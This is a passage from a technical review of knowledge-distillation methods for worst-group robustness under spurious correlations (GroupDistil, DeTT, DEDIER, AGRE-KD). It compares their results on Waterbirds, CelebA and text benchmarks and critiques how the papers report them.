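The method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on BFFHQ and 8% on BG-COCO, relative to the original scores. When the teacher was trained on skewed data and the student's data is balanced, the method helps partly because its selection removes many minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the teacher's. The student then learns less from the teacher's errors on the minority group, but it also trains on fewer examples from that group.

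## If groups are known, should the teacher, the student or both be trained for the worst case?

A developer who knows each training image's group can use a worst-case loss for the teacher, the student or both. In the broadest comparison of these options, which covered classes rather than groups defined by a spurious feature, using a worst-case loss for only one of the two networks usually worked best. On Waterbirds, a student trained with group weights had higher worst-group accuracy than a standard student of the same robust teacher, but its average accuracy was almost nine points lower.

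### Three losses for each network

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, measured worst-class accuracy, which is a network's lowest accuracy on any class. For a task with m classes, let L_y be the average loss on class y and π_y the share of training images in that class. They trained teachers on three losses:

- standard: Σ_y π_y L_y
- balanced: (1/m) Σ_y L_y
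- worst-case: max over y of L_y

The student can use the same three, but it learns only from the teacher's probabilities (α = 1). Its loss for class y therefore counts every image in proportion to the teacher's probability for that class:

L_y = Σᵢ p_y(xᵢ) ℓ(y, xᵢ) / Σᵢ p_y(xᵢ)

An image that the teacher considers 70% cat and 30% dog counts as 0.7 of a cat and 0.3 of a dog. The teacher and student can each be trained with one of three losses, which gives nine combinations. If all classes are equally common, the standard and balanced losses are the same, leaving four combinations.

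### How the worst-case training works

The algorithm is a variant of group DRO that treats each class as a group:

1. Calculate the teacher's probabilities for the training images and for a held-out validation set.
2. Give each class a weight λ_y, with all the weights adding up to 1.
3. Measure the student's error R_y on each class of the validation set, again counting images by the teacher's probabilities.
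4. Multiply each λ_y by exp(γR_y), with γ = 0.1, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Train the student for a few steps on a margin-based loss that uses the new weights.
6. Repeat from step 3, and keep the last version of the student.

At each update, the weight of a class with 50% error grows about 4% relative to that of a class with 10% error. The errors come from a validation set because a large network can fit every training image, so its training errors may not show which classes are hard.

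As with standard group DRO, ordinary loss weights stop helping once the network fits every training image. The margin-based loss instead requires a larger lead for classes with a high cost c_y, which is λ_y divided by the teacher's average probability for the class. Apart from a constant factor, the loss on one image is

Σ_y p_y · log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(log(c_y/c_j) − (f_y − f_j)))

where f_y is the student's score for class y. If c_y is ten times c_j, the student's score for y needs an extra lead of about 2.3 to get the same loss. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to c_y·p_y. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to a common class and 40% to a rare one whose cost is twice as high. The student's target is then 43% for the common class and 57% for the rare one, so it learns to choose the rare class.

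Worst-case teachers go through the same procedure, with true labels in place of a teacher's probabilities.

### Results for the different combinations

Wang and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They also made skewed versions, in which the most common class had 83 to 100 times as many training images as the rarest. In the main comparison, the teacher and student had the same architecture, ResNet-56 for the CIFAR sets and ResNet-18 for TinyImageNet.

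The columns show which network was trained with the worst-case loss. The other was trained with the standard loss, except in the last column. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, in per cent. For the skewed TinyImageNet, the second number is the mean accuracy on the ten worst classes.

| Dataset | Neither | Teacher | Student | Both | Student, with balanced teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
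| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 / 87.7 | 94.1 / 90.1 | 92.5 / 90.9 | 89.6 / 85.1 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6 / 43.8 | 73.7 / 45.3 | 68.7 / 43.0 | 54.8 / 27.6 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 57.8 / 6.3 | 55.4 / 10.5 | 49.8 / 10.0 | 46.1 / 16.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 69.5 / 36.7 | 81.0 / 71.2 | 76.8 / 63.9 | 76.7 / 69.2 | 80.8 / 75.6 |
| CIFAR-100, skewed | 43.9 / 0.0 | 47.9 / 7.3 | 33.8 / 9.1 | 36.8 / 10.3 | 34.1 / 12.5 |
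| TinyImageNet, skewed | 26.1 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 1.9 | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.1 / 3.3 | 35.4 / 4.9 |

Training only the teacher with a worst-case loss was the safest choice. It raised worst-class accuracy on all six datasets and lowered average accuracy on the balanced ones by at most 2.5 points. Training only the student with a worst-case loss lowered average accuracy on the balanced datasets by up to eight points and did not raise worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100. On the skewed datasets, a balanced teacher with a worst-case student had the highest worst-class accuracy.

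Training both the teacher and the student with the worst-case loss gave the best result only on the balanced TinyImageNet, and that result is doubtful. The test set has about 25 images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by four percentage points. In a longer preprint of the same work (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022), the ranking was reversed, with 6.0% when both were trained this way and 17.8% when only the student was.

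In the preprint, when both models were trained with the worst-case loss, replacing the teacher's probabilities with true validation labels in step 3 raised worst-class accuracy from 27.6% to 42.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.2% to 74.7% on the skewed CIFAR-10. Much of the harm from training both models this way therefore seems to come from measuring the student's errors with the teacher's own labels. With true labels, using the worst-case loss for both models beat using it for the teacher alone on the two skewed CIFAR sets, but still not on the balanced ones.

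The experiments with skewed training data had an unusually helpful validation set because it was balanced. For CIFAR-10, it contained about 500 images of every class, while the rarest class had only about 50 training images.

Results also depended heavily on the individual teacher. On the skewed CIFAR-10, standard distillation scored 36.7% when ten students shared one teacher but 60.1% when each student had a newly trained teacher. The reported standard error for the shared teacher was only 0.3 points because it left out variation between teachers. With new teachers on CIFAR-100, using the worst-case loss for both teacher and student still scored much lower than using it for the teacher alone (31.1% versus 47.8%).

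### Smaller students

The preprint includes students smaller than their teachers. The numbers below have the same format as before, except that the second ImageNet number is the mean of the 50 worst classes.

| Dataset and networks | Neither | Teacher | Student | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 to ResNet-32 | 93.7 / 86.4 | 93.4 / 89.6 | 92.2 / 89.6 | 88.7 / 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 to ResNet-32 | 73.2 / 41.8 | 71.4 / 45.7 | 62.3 / 38.9 | 52.9 / 19.2 |
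| ImageNet, ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 65.0 / 20.6 | 60.2 / 23.9 | 64.5 / 22.4 | 58.0 / 21.6 |

On CIFAR, the pattern is the same as for students of the teacher's size. On ImageNet, the worst-case teacher again gave the best result for the worst classes, but it lowered average accuracy by 4.7 points, while a worst-case student lowered it by 0.5. The worst-case students on ImageNet used true validation labels, which may have helped them.

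### Trading average accuracy for worst-class accuracy

Developers rarely want to maximise worst-class accuracy at any price, so Wang and colleagues also tested a mixed loss:

(1 − r) · balanced loss + r · worst-case loss

They set r separately for the teacher and the student and plotted average accuracy against worst-class accuracy for each pair of values. On CIFAR-10, the best pairs formed a roughly concave curve, so the first gains in worst-class accuracy lowered average accuracy only a little and later gains lowered it more. A higher r for the student usually lowered average accuracy, while the teacher's r had a less regular effect. On the skewed CIFAR sets, some ResNet-32 students had a better trade-off than the ResNet-56 teachers.

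For each dataset, the researchers then picked the pair with the highest worst-class validation accuracy among those whose average accuracy was about as high as standard distillation's. The table compares the students from these pairs with standard distillation and with group DRO without a teacher.

| Dataset | Standard distillation | Selected mixture | Group DRO, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 / 87.7 | 94.3 / 90.1 | 92.3 / 89.3 |
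| CIFAR-100 | 74.6 / 43.8 | 73.2 / 48.4 | 65.2 / 43.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.8 / 6.3 | 58.1 / 9.5 | 48.8 / 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 77.4 / 60.1 | 79.0 / 75.4 | 74.4 / 59.9 |
| CIFAR-100, skewed | 46.0 / 0.0 | 43.9 / 14.5 | 40.5 / 0.2 |
| TinyImageNet, skewed | 26.1 / 0.0 | 26.9 / 6.0 | 27.8 / 0.0 |

The selected mixtures improved accuracy on the worst classes in every dataset and lowered average accuracy by at most about two points. On CIFAR-10, the gain came from a teacher trained with a small weight on the worst-case loss (r = 0.25) and a student trained without that loss (r = 0).

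### Why a better teacher can have a worse student

Among the teachers, the worst-case ones had the highest worst-class accuracy on all six datasets, but they often produced less robust students when the student also used the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, the standard teacher scored 86.5% on its worst class and the worst-case teacher scored 90.1%. Students trained with the worst-case loss scored 90.9% with the standard teacher and 85.1% with the worst-case teacher.

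The finding is narrower than it may sound, because among students trained with the standard loss, the teacher that did better on the worst class did not have the worse student on any of the six datasets. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) fits this pattern. Its distillation method relies on the teacher for robustness to a group attribute, and more robust teachers had fairer students on the CIFAR-10B dataset.

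Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by the teacher's calibration. They call a teacher well calibrated for class y if its probability p_y(x) is proportional to η_y(x), the true probability that an image like x belongs to class y. The teacher can meet this condition even if p_y(x) is always too high or too low by the same factor. This differs from the usual sense of calibration, in which a network's confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the images it calls pandas with 80% confidence are pandas.

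Their theorem concerns the gap between the worst-case loss that the student minimises, which uses the teacher's probabilities, and the true worst-case loss. If the loss on one example is at most B, this gap is at most

B · max over y of E|p_y(x)/p̄_y − η_y(x)/π_y| + estimation error

where p̄_y is the teacher's average probability for class y and E is the average over all images. The first term is the calibration error. The estimation error comes from having a limited number of training images.

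An invented example shows how an accurate teacher can still be badly calibrated. Suppose 1,000 images of pandas and cats fall into three sets:

| Set | Images | Pandas | Calibrated teacher's panda probability | Overconfident teacher's panda probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 90% | 99% |
| B | 200 | 60 | 30% | 2% |
| C | 700 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Both teachers label only the images in set A as pandas. They classify 930 images correctly, the most possible here, including 90 of the 150 pandas, so their worst-class accuracy is 60%.

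Suppose a worst-case student can label either set A alone or both A and B as pandas. By the calibrated teacher's probabilities, labelling A alone gets 60% of the pandas right, while labelling both sets gets 100% of the pandas and 82% of the cats right. The student therefore labels both sets as pandas, and its true worst-class accuracy is 82%. By the overconfident teacher's probabilities, labelling A alone gets 96% of the pandas right, and adding B would reduce accuracy on cats to 78%. The student therefore labels only A as pandas, and its true worst-class accuracy is 60%. The two teachers make identical predictions, but the overconfident teacher's calibration error is 0.72 and the calibrated teacher's is zero.

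A second theorem covers only students large enough to copy their teachers exactly. It shows that, at best, the student learns the teacher's probabilities multiplied by one constant per class. More data and longer training shrink the other terms in the bound on the student's worst-class loss, but the calibration error remains.

Calibration is a plausible explanation but still needs testing, because the experiments did not measure the teachers' calibration errors, which would require the true probabilities. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that teachers with lower calibration error tend to have more accurate students, and that adjusting the teacher's temperature to improve calibration helps. Those results cover overall performance, not the worst class.

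### What carries over from classes to spurious-feature groups

None of these experiments used groups defined by a spurious feature. Minimising the largest loss and updating weights on held-out data both apply directly to such groups, as does the trade-off between average and worst-case accuracy.

The theory applies less well to groups, because it treats all waterbirds as one class. A teacher could classify every Waterbirds training image correctly and with full confidence, except for waterbirds on land, which it always classifies as landbirds. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero, but its largest calibration error over the two classes would be only 0.10, on a scale that runs to 2. Low calibration error for each class therefore doesn't guarantee low calibration error for each group.

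Multiplying the probabilities by a constant for each class is also too crude. A higher constant for "waterbird" would help with waterbirds on land, but it would also push landbirds on water towards the wrong answer. The student needs a separate weight for each group, and the teacher's outputs can't supply these weights because they contain no explicit estimate of the background. Someone has to provide group labels for the student's training data.

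### Weighting the distillation loss by group

Vilouras, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, used such labels in a method called GroupDistil. It calculates the usual distillation loss separately for each group, L_g, and minimises

Σ_g w_g L_g

The weights follow the group DRO rule. At each step, the algorithm multiplies w_g by exp(0.01·L_g), rescales the weights to add up to 1 and then updates the student. If one group's loss stays 1.5 above another's, its weight relative to that group's doubles in about 46 steps, or a little more than one pass through Waterbirds in batches of 128 images.

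On Waterbirds, the teacher was a ResNet-50 trained with group DRO, and the student was a ResNet-18 distilled with α = 0.9 and τ = 4. The distilled students' scores are means of three runs.

| Network | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher, group DRO | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-18, group DRO, no teacher | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-18, standard distillation | 95.2% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-18, GroupDistil | 86.6% | 81.7% |

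GroupDistil raised worst-group accuracy by 3.7 points over standard distillation but lowered the average by 8.6. The paper labels the average "adjusted", which probably means it weights each group by its share of the training set. If so, the student became considerably worse on the common groups. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank mainly because the average fell, though Vilouras and colleagues interpret the small gap as a sign that the student does not rely on the background.

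GroupDistil's 2.1-point lead over group DRO without a teacher is also modest, given a spread of 0.8 points between its runs and no reported spread for the baseline. Dropping the true labels might work as well as using group weights. Lee and Lee's Waterbirds student, trained without true labels (α = 1) and without using group labels itself, lost 5.9 points relative to its teacher, while GroupDistil lost 5.1. The two studies used different teachers and settings, so a direct comparison would need GroupDistil and standard distillation at α = 1 from the same teacher.

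The second test used M&Ms, a collection of heart MRI scans from several makes of scanner. The task was to distinguish patients with a thickened heart muscle from healthy people. The training data included only two patients per class from one make of scanner, and all the test patients came from that make. The teacher was a ResNet-18 trained with group DRO, and the student was a DenseNet-121, another image network.

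| Rare scanner | Test patients | Teacher | Student, group DRO, no teacher | Standard distillation | GroupDistil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 6 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 55.8% ± 7.0 | 62.8% ± 4.9 |
| Canon | 16 | 62.2% | 56.2% | 64.2% ± 7.4 | 66.5% ± 2.8 |

These results are too uncertain to support a conclusion about robustness. One GE patient accounts for a sixth of the test images. The GE teacher also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a student could learn almost nothing from it. The scores are average accuracies on the rare scanner and do not show the accuracy for each class.

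### Tests of the same choice on spurious-feature groups

GroupDistil, by Vilouras and colleagues, trains both the teacher and the student with a worst-case loss. On Waterbirds, this worked better than using that loss for the teacher alone. The result differs from what Wang and colleagues found on balanced classes, but agrees with what they found on skewed classes when the validation labels were true. Vilouras and colleagues did not test a group-weighted student with an ordinary teacher, so it is unclear whether the student needed a robust teacher.

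Cheng and colleagues ran the closest later test. They debiased both networks and found that adding the teacher usually lowered an image student's worst-group accuracy. They suggest, as one explanation, that the student may pick up additional spurious correlations by matching the scores of a teacher that is still partly biased. They did not test debiasing the teacher alone. Lee and Lee did, but without a group-weighted student. None of these studies compares all the options on Waterbirds or a similar dataset.

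On present evidence, the safest choice is to make the teacher robust and check the student on every group. If the student does poorly on any group and its training data have group labels, a developer could try both adding group weights to distillation and debiasing the small network without a teacher, then keep whichever network does better on held-out groups.

### The cost of group labels

Group labels are easy to get when they are recorded during data collection, as the scanner or hospital often is for medical images. They take a lot of work when a person has to inspect every image for a feature such as its background, and they are unavailable if nobody has noticed the shortcut. Vilouras and colleagues list the need for full group labels as a limitation of their method.

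Labelling a smaller set saves work only if that set contains enough rare examples. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the Waterbirds validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set but has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many. The dataset's makers arranged this deliberately. A developer drawing images with the same skew as the training set would have to label about 11,400 to find that many.

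*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO also takes more computing time than ordinary training. In that comparison, group DRO and last-layer retraining had the same number of minority examples, so all the extra labels group DRO used were for common groups.

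## Can the loss be repaired without group labels in the training data?

Two methods, DeTT and DEDIER, repair most of the loss on the standard benchmarks without group labels in the student's training set. Both give extra weight to training examples that a model gets wrong. Apart from one doubtful result on MultiNLI, their students' worst-group accuracy was at most four points below their teachers'. However, both sets of experiments used teachers trained with a group label on every example, and group-labelled validation data to choose the settings. A developer with that validation data could instead retrain the small network's last layer on it, without any teacher, which works almost as well.

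### DeTT: a copied last layer and extra weight on errors

Lee and Lee designed DeTT, short for Debiasing by Teacher Transplanting, to repair the losses they had measured. It combines SimKD with the reweighting from JTT:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a short time and collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Copy the teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it, as in SimKD.
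3. Train the rest of the student to match the teacher's final features, with extra weight on the collected errors.

The student minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ‖Π(φ_S(xᵢ)) − φ_T(xᵢ)‖²

where wᵢ is a fixed number λ for the collected errors and 1 for everything else. The true labels serve only to find the errors. The first model has to stop early, because a network that fits every training image leaves no errors to collect. Lee and Lee stopped it after 60 passes through Waterbirds but after only two through CelebA.

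Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Robust teacher | DeTT student | Change in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.9 / 90.8 | 90.1 / 87.5 | −3.3 |
| CelebA | 92.9 / 90.7 | 92.8 / 89.5 | −1.2 |
| CivilComments | 85.0 / 78.9 | 86.7 / 75.0 | −3.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.3 / 78.8 | 74.8 / 70.2 | −8.6 |

Output distillation at α = 1 lost 5.9, 6.3 and 4.9 points on the first three datasets, so DeTT recovered about half of the loss on Waterbirds and most of it on CelebA. The one-point improvement on CivilComments is smaller than the spread between runs.

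The Waterbirds student also relied much less on the background than the SimKD student did. Its accuracy on landbirds differed by 4.3 points between the two backgrounds, compared with 18.0 for SimKD.

Lee and Lee's published group sizes after reweighting give an idea of which images received extra weight. If each error adds 100 to the size of its group, the first model got these images wrong:

| Group | Training images | Errors |
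|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 59 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 46 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 112 |

The main DeTT results used λ = 50, but adding 50 per error would require 92 errors among only 56 waterbirds on land. The published sizes therefore probably come from JTT, which used a weight of 100 on this dataset.

More than half of these errors are on images whose background matches the bird, so the selection is imprecise. Giving the errors a weight of 50 would still weaken the spurious correlation considerably, with water behind about 74% of the waterbirds and 44% of the landbirds instead of 95% and 5%.

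### Is the copied layer necessary?

Lee and Lee tested the two parts of DeTT separately on the image datasets. The last two columns show worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Last layer copied | Errors reweighted | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distillation, α = 1 | No | No | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| SimKD | Yes | No | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| Reweighted output distillation | No | Yes | 86.3% | 89.1% |
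| DeTT | Yes | Yes | 87.5% | 89.5% |

They conclude that both the reweighting and the copied last layer are essential, but the scores give little support for the copied layer. Adding reweighting to a student with a copied last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 16.1 points on Waterbirds. When the student already had reweighting, copying the layer added only 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. Those gains are no larger than the spread between runs, which was 1.2 points for reweighted output distillation on Waterbirds and 2.2 on CelebA.

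Copying the teacher's last layer usually requires a projector, which makes the student larger. Lee and Lee list this as a major limitation because developers often optimise a network's architecture for a particular device. Reweighted output distillation does not need a projector, but Lee and Lee did not test it on text.

The size of the weight also matters on Waterbirds:

| Weight on errors | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
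|---|---|---|
| None (SimKD) | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 88.0% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 89.5% |

With a weight of 5, DeTT was eight points worse on Waterbirds than output distillation without reweighting. The best weight was the largest tested, so a larger one might do better. On CelebA the weight made little difference, and two of the three values gave slightly lower scores than no reweighting. Lee and Lee acknowledge that finding a good weight depends on group-labelled validation examples.

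### DEDIER: weights from the student's own early layers

DeTT uses a separate model to weight the training examples and fixes those weights before the student's training begins. DEDIER (Debiased Distillation using Early Readouts) takes its weights from the student and updates them during training.

Tiwari and colleagues based their method on an observation about ordinary training. They trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one pass, then fitted a linear classifier to the features at each layer. The classifiers at the early layers got nearly every minority-group image wrong, and they were more confident in those errors than in their errors on other groups. Networks tend to learn simple features such as backgrounds in their early layers, so a confident error there suggests that the shortcut predicts the wrong label for that image. Errors alone are a crude signal, because only about 10% to 20%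 of the misclassified examples belonged to the worst group.

The method has four steps:

1. Give every training example a weight of 1 and train the student for one pass on the teacher's outputs.
2. Attach a small extra classifier to an early layer of the student and train it for one pass on the true labels.
3. Keep a weight of 1 for the examples that the extra classifier gets right and raise the weight of those it gets wrong.
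4. Train the student for another pass with the new weights, then repeat from step 2.

For an example that the extra classifier gets wrong, the weight is

w = exp(β · m^κ)

where m is the classifier's confidence margin, its highest probability minus its second highest. The settings β and κ control the size of the weights and how they vary with confidence. (The paper writes α for κ.) The weight multiplies the usual teacher term, and the student learns from the teacher alone.

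On Waterbirds, the chosen settings were β = 4 and κ = 0.05. Suppose the extra classifier assigns a 90% probability of "landbird" to a waterbird on land. The margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the weight is exp(4 × 0.8^0.05), or about 52. With a probability of 55%, the margin would be 0.1 and the weight about 35. If the classifier had been correct, the weight would have stayed at 1.

With these settings, the weight therefore depends much more on whether the classifier is wrong than on how confident it is, and most errors get a weight close to DeTT's 50. Confidence matters more with the MultiNLI settings (β = 3, κ = 0.2), where the same two margins give weights of about 18 and 7.

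The sensitivity test on Waterbirds also gives little reason to think that weighting errors by confidence is important. Setting κ to 0.5 changes the two weights in the example to about 36 and 3.5, but worst-group accuracy was still 89.5%, compared with 90.3% for the chosen settings. Across all eight combinations of β and κ, worst-group accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 90.8%. DEDIER seems less sensitive to its weights than DeTT, although the test did not include a weight for confident errors as low as DeTT's 5.

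By the end of training, the average weight was 49 for waterbirds on land and 39 for landbirds on water, compared with 11 for waterbirds on water and 3 for landbirds on land. Images whose background conflicts with the bird supplied about 31% of the total weight, although they make up 5% of the images. The highest possible weight at these settings is about 55, so the early layer was still misclassifying most waterbirds on land, even though the finished student classified new images of them well.

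### DEDIER's results against its own teachers

| Dataset | Robust teacher | DEDIER student | Change in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.6 / 91.4 | 92.1 / 89.8 | −1.6 |
| CelebA | 92.7 / 90.0 | 93.2 / 89.6 | −0.4 |
| CivilComments | 86.1 / 76.7 | 84.4 / 78.3 | +1.6 |
| MultiNLI | 81.4 / 77.7 | 80.1 / 78.9 | +1.2 |

These are the smallest losses that any of the distillation studies report for students much smaller than their teachers on all four datasets. On Waterbirds, the student scored lowest on waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Its accuracy on landbirds on water was 92.1%, slightly higher than the teacher's 91.7%, so reliance on the background can't explain most of the remaining shortfall.

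The two text students scored higher than their teachers on the worst group and lower on average, as might happen if the extra weight acted as a second round of debiasing. But the MultiNLI comparison is uncertain, because both of the teacher's scores are identical to those Sagawa and colleagues published for group DRO in 2019 and may not be measurements of the teacher that trained this student.

DEDIER is essentially output distillation with extra weight on errors, so its closest rival is Lee and Lee's reweighted output distillation. That method reached 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, 3.5 and 0.5 points below DEDIER. Tiwari and colleagues attribute their results to weights that adapt as the student learns. They plot how the weights change over time but do not compare them with early-layer weights fixed at the start, so the benefit of updating them is unproven. They do show that, on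 Waterbirds, attaching the extra classifier to an early layer gave better worst-group accuracy than attaching it to the final one.

### How much better is DEDIER than DeTT?

The DEDIER paper presents a larger advantage over earlier methods than its experiments support, because DEDIER's students and the distilled baselines learned from different teachers. The paper's scores for group DRO, ordinary training, JTT, standard distillation and SimKD match Lee and Lee's to the last digit, including the spreads, so the distilled baselines learned from Lee and Lee's teachers.

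Comparing each student with its own teacher partly corrects for this. DeTT lost 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, while DEDIER lost 1.6 and 0.4. DEDIER still does better, but by 1.7 and 0.8 points. The difference on CelebA is too small to interpret, given a spread of 1.7 points between DEDIER's runs.

Tuning may explain part of the rest. The search ranges for DEDIER contain 720 combinations of settings, while those for DeTT contain a few dozen. Tiwari and colleagues chose among these combinations by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

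The two papers also disagree about DeTT's own score on MultiNLI:

| Source of the DeTT score | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | 74.8% ± 0.49 | 70.2% ± 0.06 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 78.9% ± 0.49 | 77.9% ± 0.06 |

The means differ by up to 7.7 points, but the spreads are the same, and new runs would almost certainly have changed the spreads. The higher scores could come from an unpublished correction or a copying error. DEDIER's lead over DeTT on MultiNLI is 8.7 or 1.0 points, depending on which score is right.

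Its 27.9-point lead over standard distillation on MultiNLI is no more reliable, because it depends on the faulty DistilBERT baselines discussed earlier. Fasth and Singh (2025, *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits*) trained DistilBERT students on MultiNLI for only five passes and reached about 83% average accuracy, while Lee and Lee's standard students averaged 57%.

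Fasth and Singh's study is also the closest to an independent test of DEDIER, but it does not establish whether the method protects the worst group. They replaced the confidence margin with an uncertainty estimate from a Laplace approximation, which treats the extra classifier's parameters as a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. Their weight is exp(β · H^κ), where H is the entropy of the resulting prediction. Entropy is highest when a model is least certain, so uncertain predictions get the most weight. This is almost the opposite of DEDIER, which emphasizes confident errors.

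Fasth and Singh's student averaged 83.5% accuracy, one point below its teacher. A second student, apparently trained with the original DEDIER, averaged 83.0%, 1.1 points below its own teacher. Fasth and Singh interpret the higher average as a small improvement, but the two students trail their teachers by almost the same amount. They set out to improve group fairness but report only average accuracy.

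### AGRE-KD: more weight for less biased teachers

The third method, by Kenfack and colleagues, chooses among teachers instead of among examples. AGRE-KD stands for Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation. It needs several teachers and one extra model that is known to be biased, and works as follows:

1. For each teacher, calculate the gradient of the distillation loss, which shows how learning from that teacher would change the student.
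2. Calculate the same gradient with the biased model in the teacher's place.
3. Give a teacher less weight the more closely its gradient points in the same direction as the biased model's.
4. Update the student on the weighted sum of the teachers' losses.

In essence, the weight of teacher t is

w_t = 1 − g_t · g_b

where g_t and g_b are the teacher's and the biased model's gradients, each scaled to length 1. The dot product is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the weight lies between 0 and 2. The paper's prose on dot products contradicts its equation, but only the equation fits the aim of favouring less biased teachers.

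Suppose a student gives each label 50% for a photograph of a waterbird on land. The biased model and one teacher both predict "landbird". They would change the student in the same direction, so this teacher gets a weight of 0. A second teacher predicts "waterbird", which would change the student in the opposite direction, so it gets a weight of 2. The student then learns only from the second teacher. The method needs no group labels, but it depends on having a model whose bias resembles the shortcut in the data.

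Kenfack and colleagues tested AGRE-KD with the same ten retrained teachers as the other ensemble methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teachers | 90.9% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| AGRE-KD student | 87.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| Small network, no teacher, last layer retrained | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |

The student scored 3.0 points lower than its teachers on Waterbirds and 2.0 lower on CivilComments, but 1.8 higher on CelebA. It beat averaging the teachers by 5.0 points on Waterbirds, 8.5 on CelebA and 0.9 on CivilComments. Choosing among teachers therefore helped considerably on the image datasets, even though the last layers of all ten had already been retrained.

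### Retraining the student's last layer

In the more demanding comparison, shown in the last row of that table, AGRE-KD was 1.2 points better on Waterbirds and 3.0 points better on CelebA, but 0.6 points worse on CivilComments.

CelebA's test set has about 180 blond men, so a three-point lead is about five photographs. The advantage may be real, but AGRE-KD requires ten large teachers and a biased model, while retraining the last layer requires neither.

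Neither Lee and Lee nor Tiwari and colleagues compared their methods with last-layer retraining. Kenfack and colleagues' ResNet-18 allows a rough comparison because the test sets and basic student architecture are the same. On Waterbirds, it scored 0.8 points below DeTT and 3.1 below DEDIER. On CelebA, it scored 0.6 points below DeTT and 0.7 below DEDIER. Only DEDIER's lead on Waterbirds is large enough to suggest that the teacher helped, and differences in training between the laboratories could still explain it. The CivilComments scores are unsuitable for this comparison, for the reason given earlier.

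This is consistent with the broader finding by Cheng and colleagues that a teacher does not help debiased training, although they did not test DeTT, DEDIER or AGRE-KD.

A developer could also combine the approaches by distilling the student with extra weight on errors, then retraining its last layer on the group-balanced set. The retraining would correct a last layer that does not suit the student's features while keeping whatever those features gained from the teacher. The combination would also test more fairly whether a teacher adds anything beyond what the labelled examples can provide.

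### The group labels behind "label-free" methods

DeTT and DEDIER use no group labels in the student's own loss, but their main results depend on such labels at two other points.

The first is the teacher's training, since both methods started with group DRO teachers. The main results table in the DEDIER paper lists the teacher as trained without annotations, but the paper's appendix describes group DRO teachers for all the datasets. In these benchmarks the student trains on the same examples as its teacher, so a developer who still had the labels could train the student with group DRO or weight the distillation loss by group. The methods make more sense when someone else trained the teacher and did not release the labels.

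Lee and Lee's experiment with JTT teachers removes this dependence. Group labels then served only for choosing settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| JTT teacher | 86.0% | 77.2% |
| Output distillation, α = 1 | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| DeTT | 77.0% | 78.9% |
| Small network with JTT, no teacher | 80.5% | 77.8% |

These results are much less encouraging than those with group DRO teachers. On Waterbirds, DeTT was 9 points below its teacher and 3.5 below the small network trained directly with JTT. On CelebA, it was slightly ahead of both but more than ten points below DeTT with a group DRO teacher, so the limiting factor there was the teacher. Tiwari and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test whether DEDIER's refreshed weights would help with a JTT teacher, because it used only group DRO teachers.

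The second use of group labels is tuning. Lee and Lee chose λ with a group-labelled validation set. Tiwari and colleagues used one to choose five settings and decide when to stop training.

How much tuning depends on these labels varies by dataset. If Lee and Lee had chosen DeTT's weight on CelebA by average test accuracy, they would have picked 5 instead of 50, and worst-group accuracy would have been 88.0% instead of 89.5%. JTT, as noted earlier, lost far more on CelebA when tuned without group labels. On Waterbirds, average and worst-group test accuracy would both select 50 for DeTT, but that is a poor guide to real data because half of the test set is conflicting examples. DEDIER's two weighting settings seem fairly safe to choose without group labels, judging by its sensitivity test. The effect of stopping training by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy is unknown.

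AGRE-KD and direct last-layer retraining need fewer group labels, for only half of the validation set. All of these experiments used validation labels except Lee and Lee's distillation on ImageNet images, which used group labels only for the teacher.

### Replacing group labels with other information

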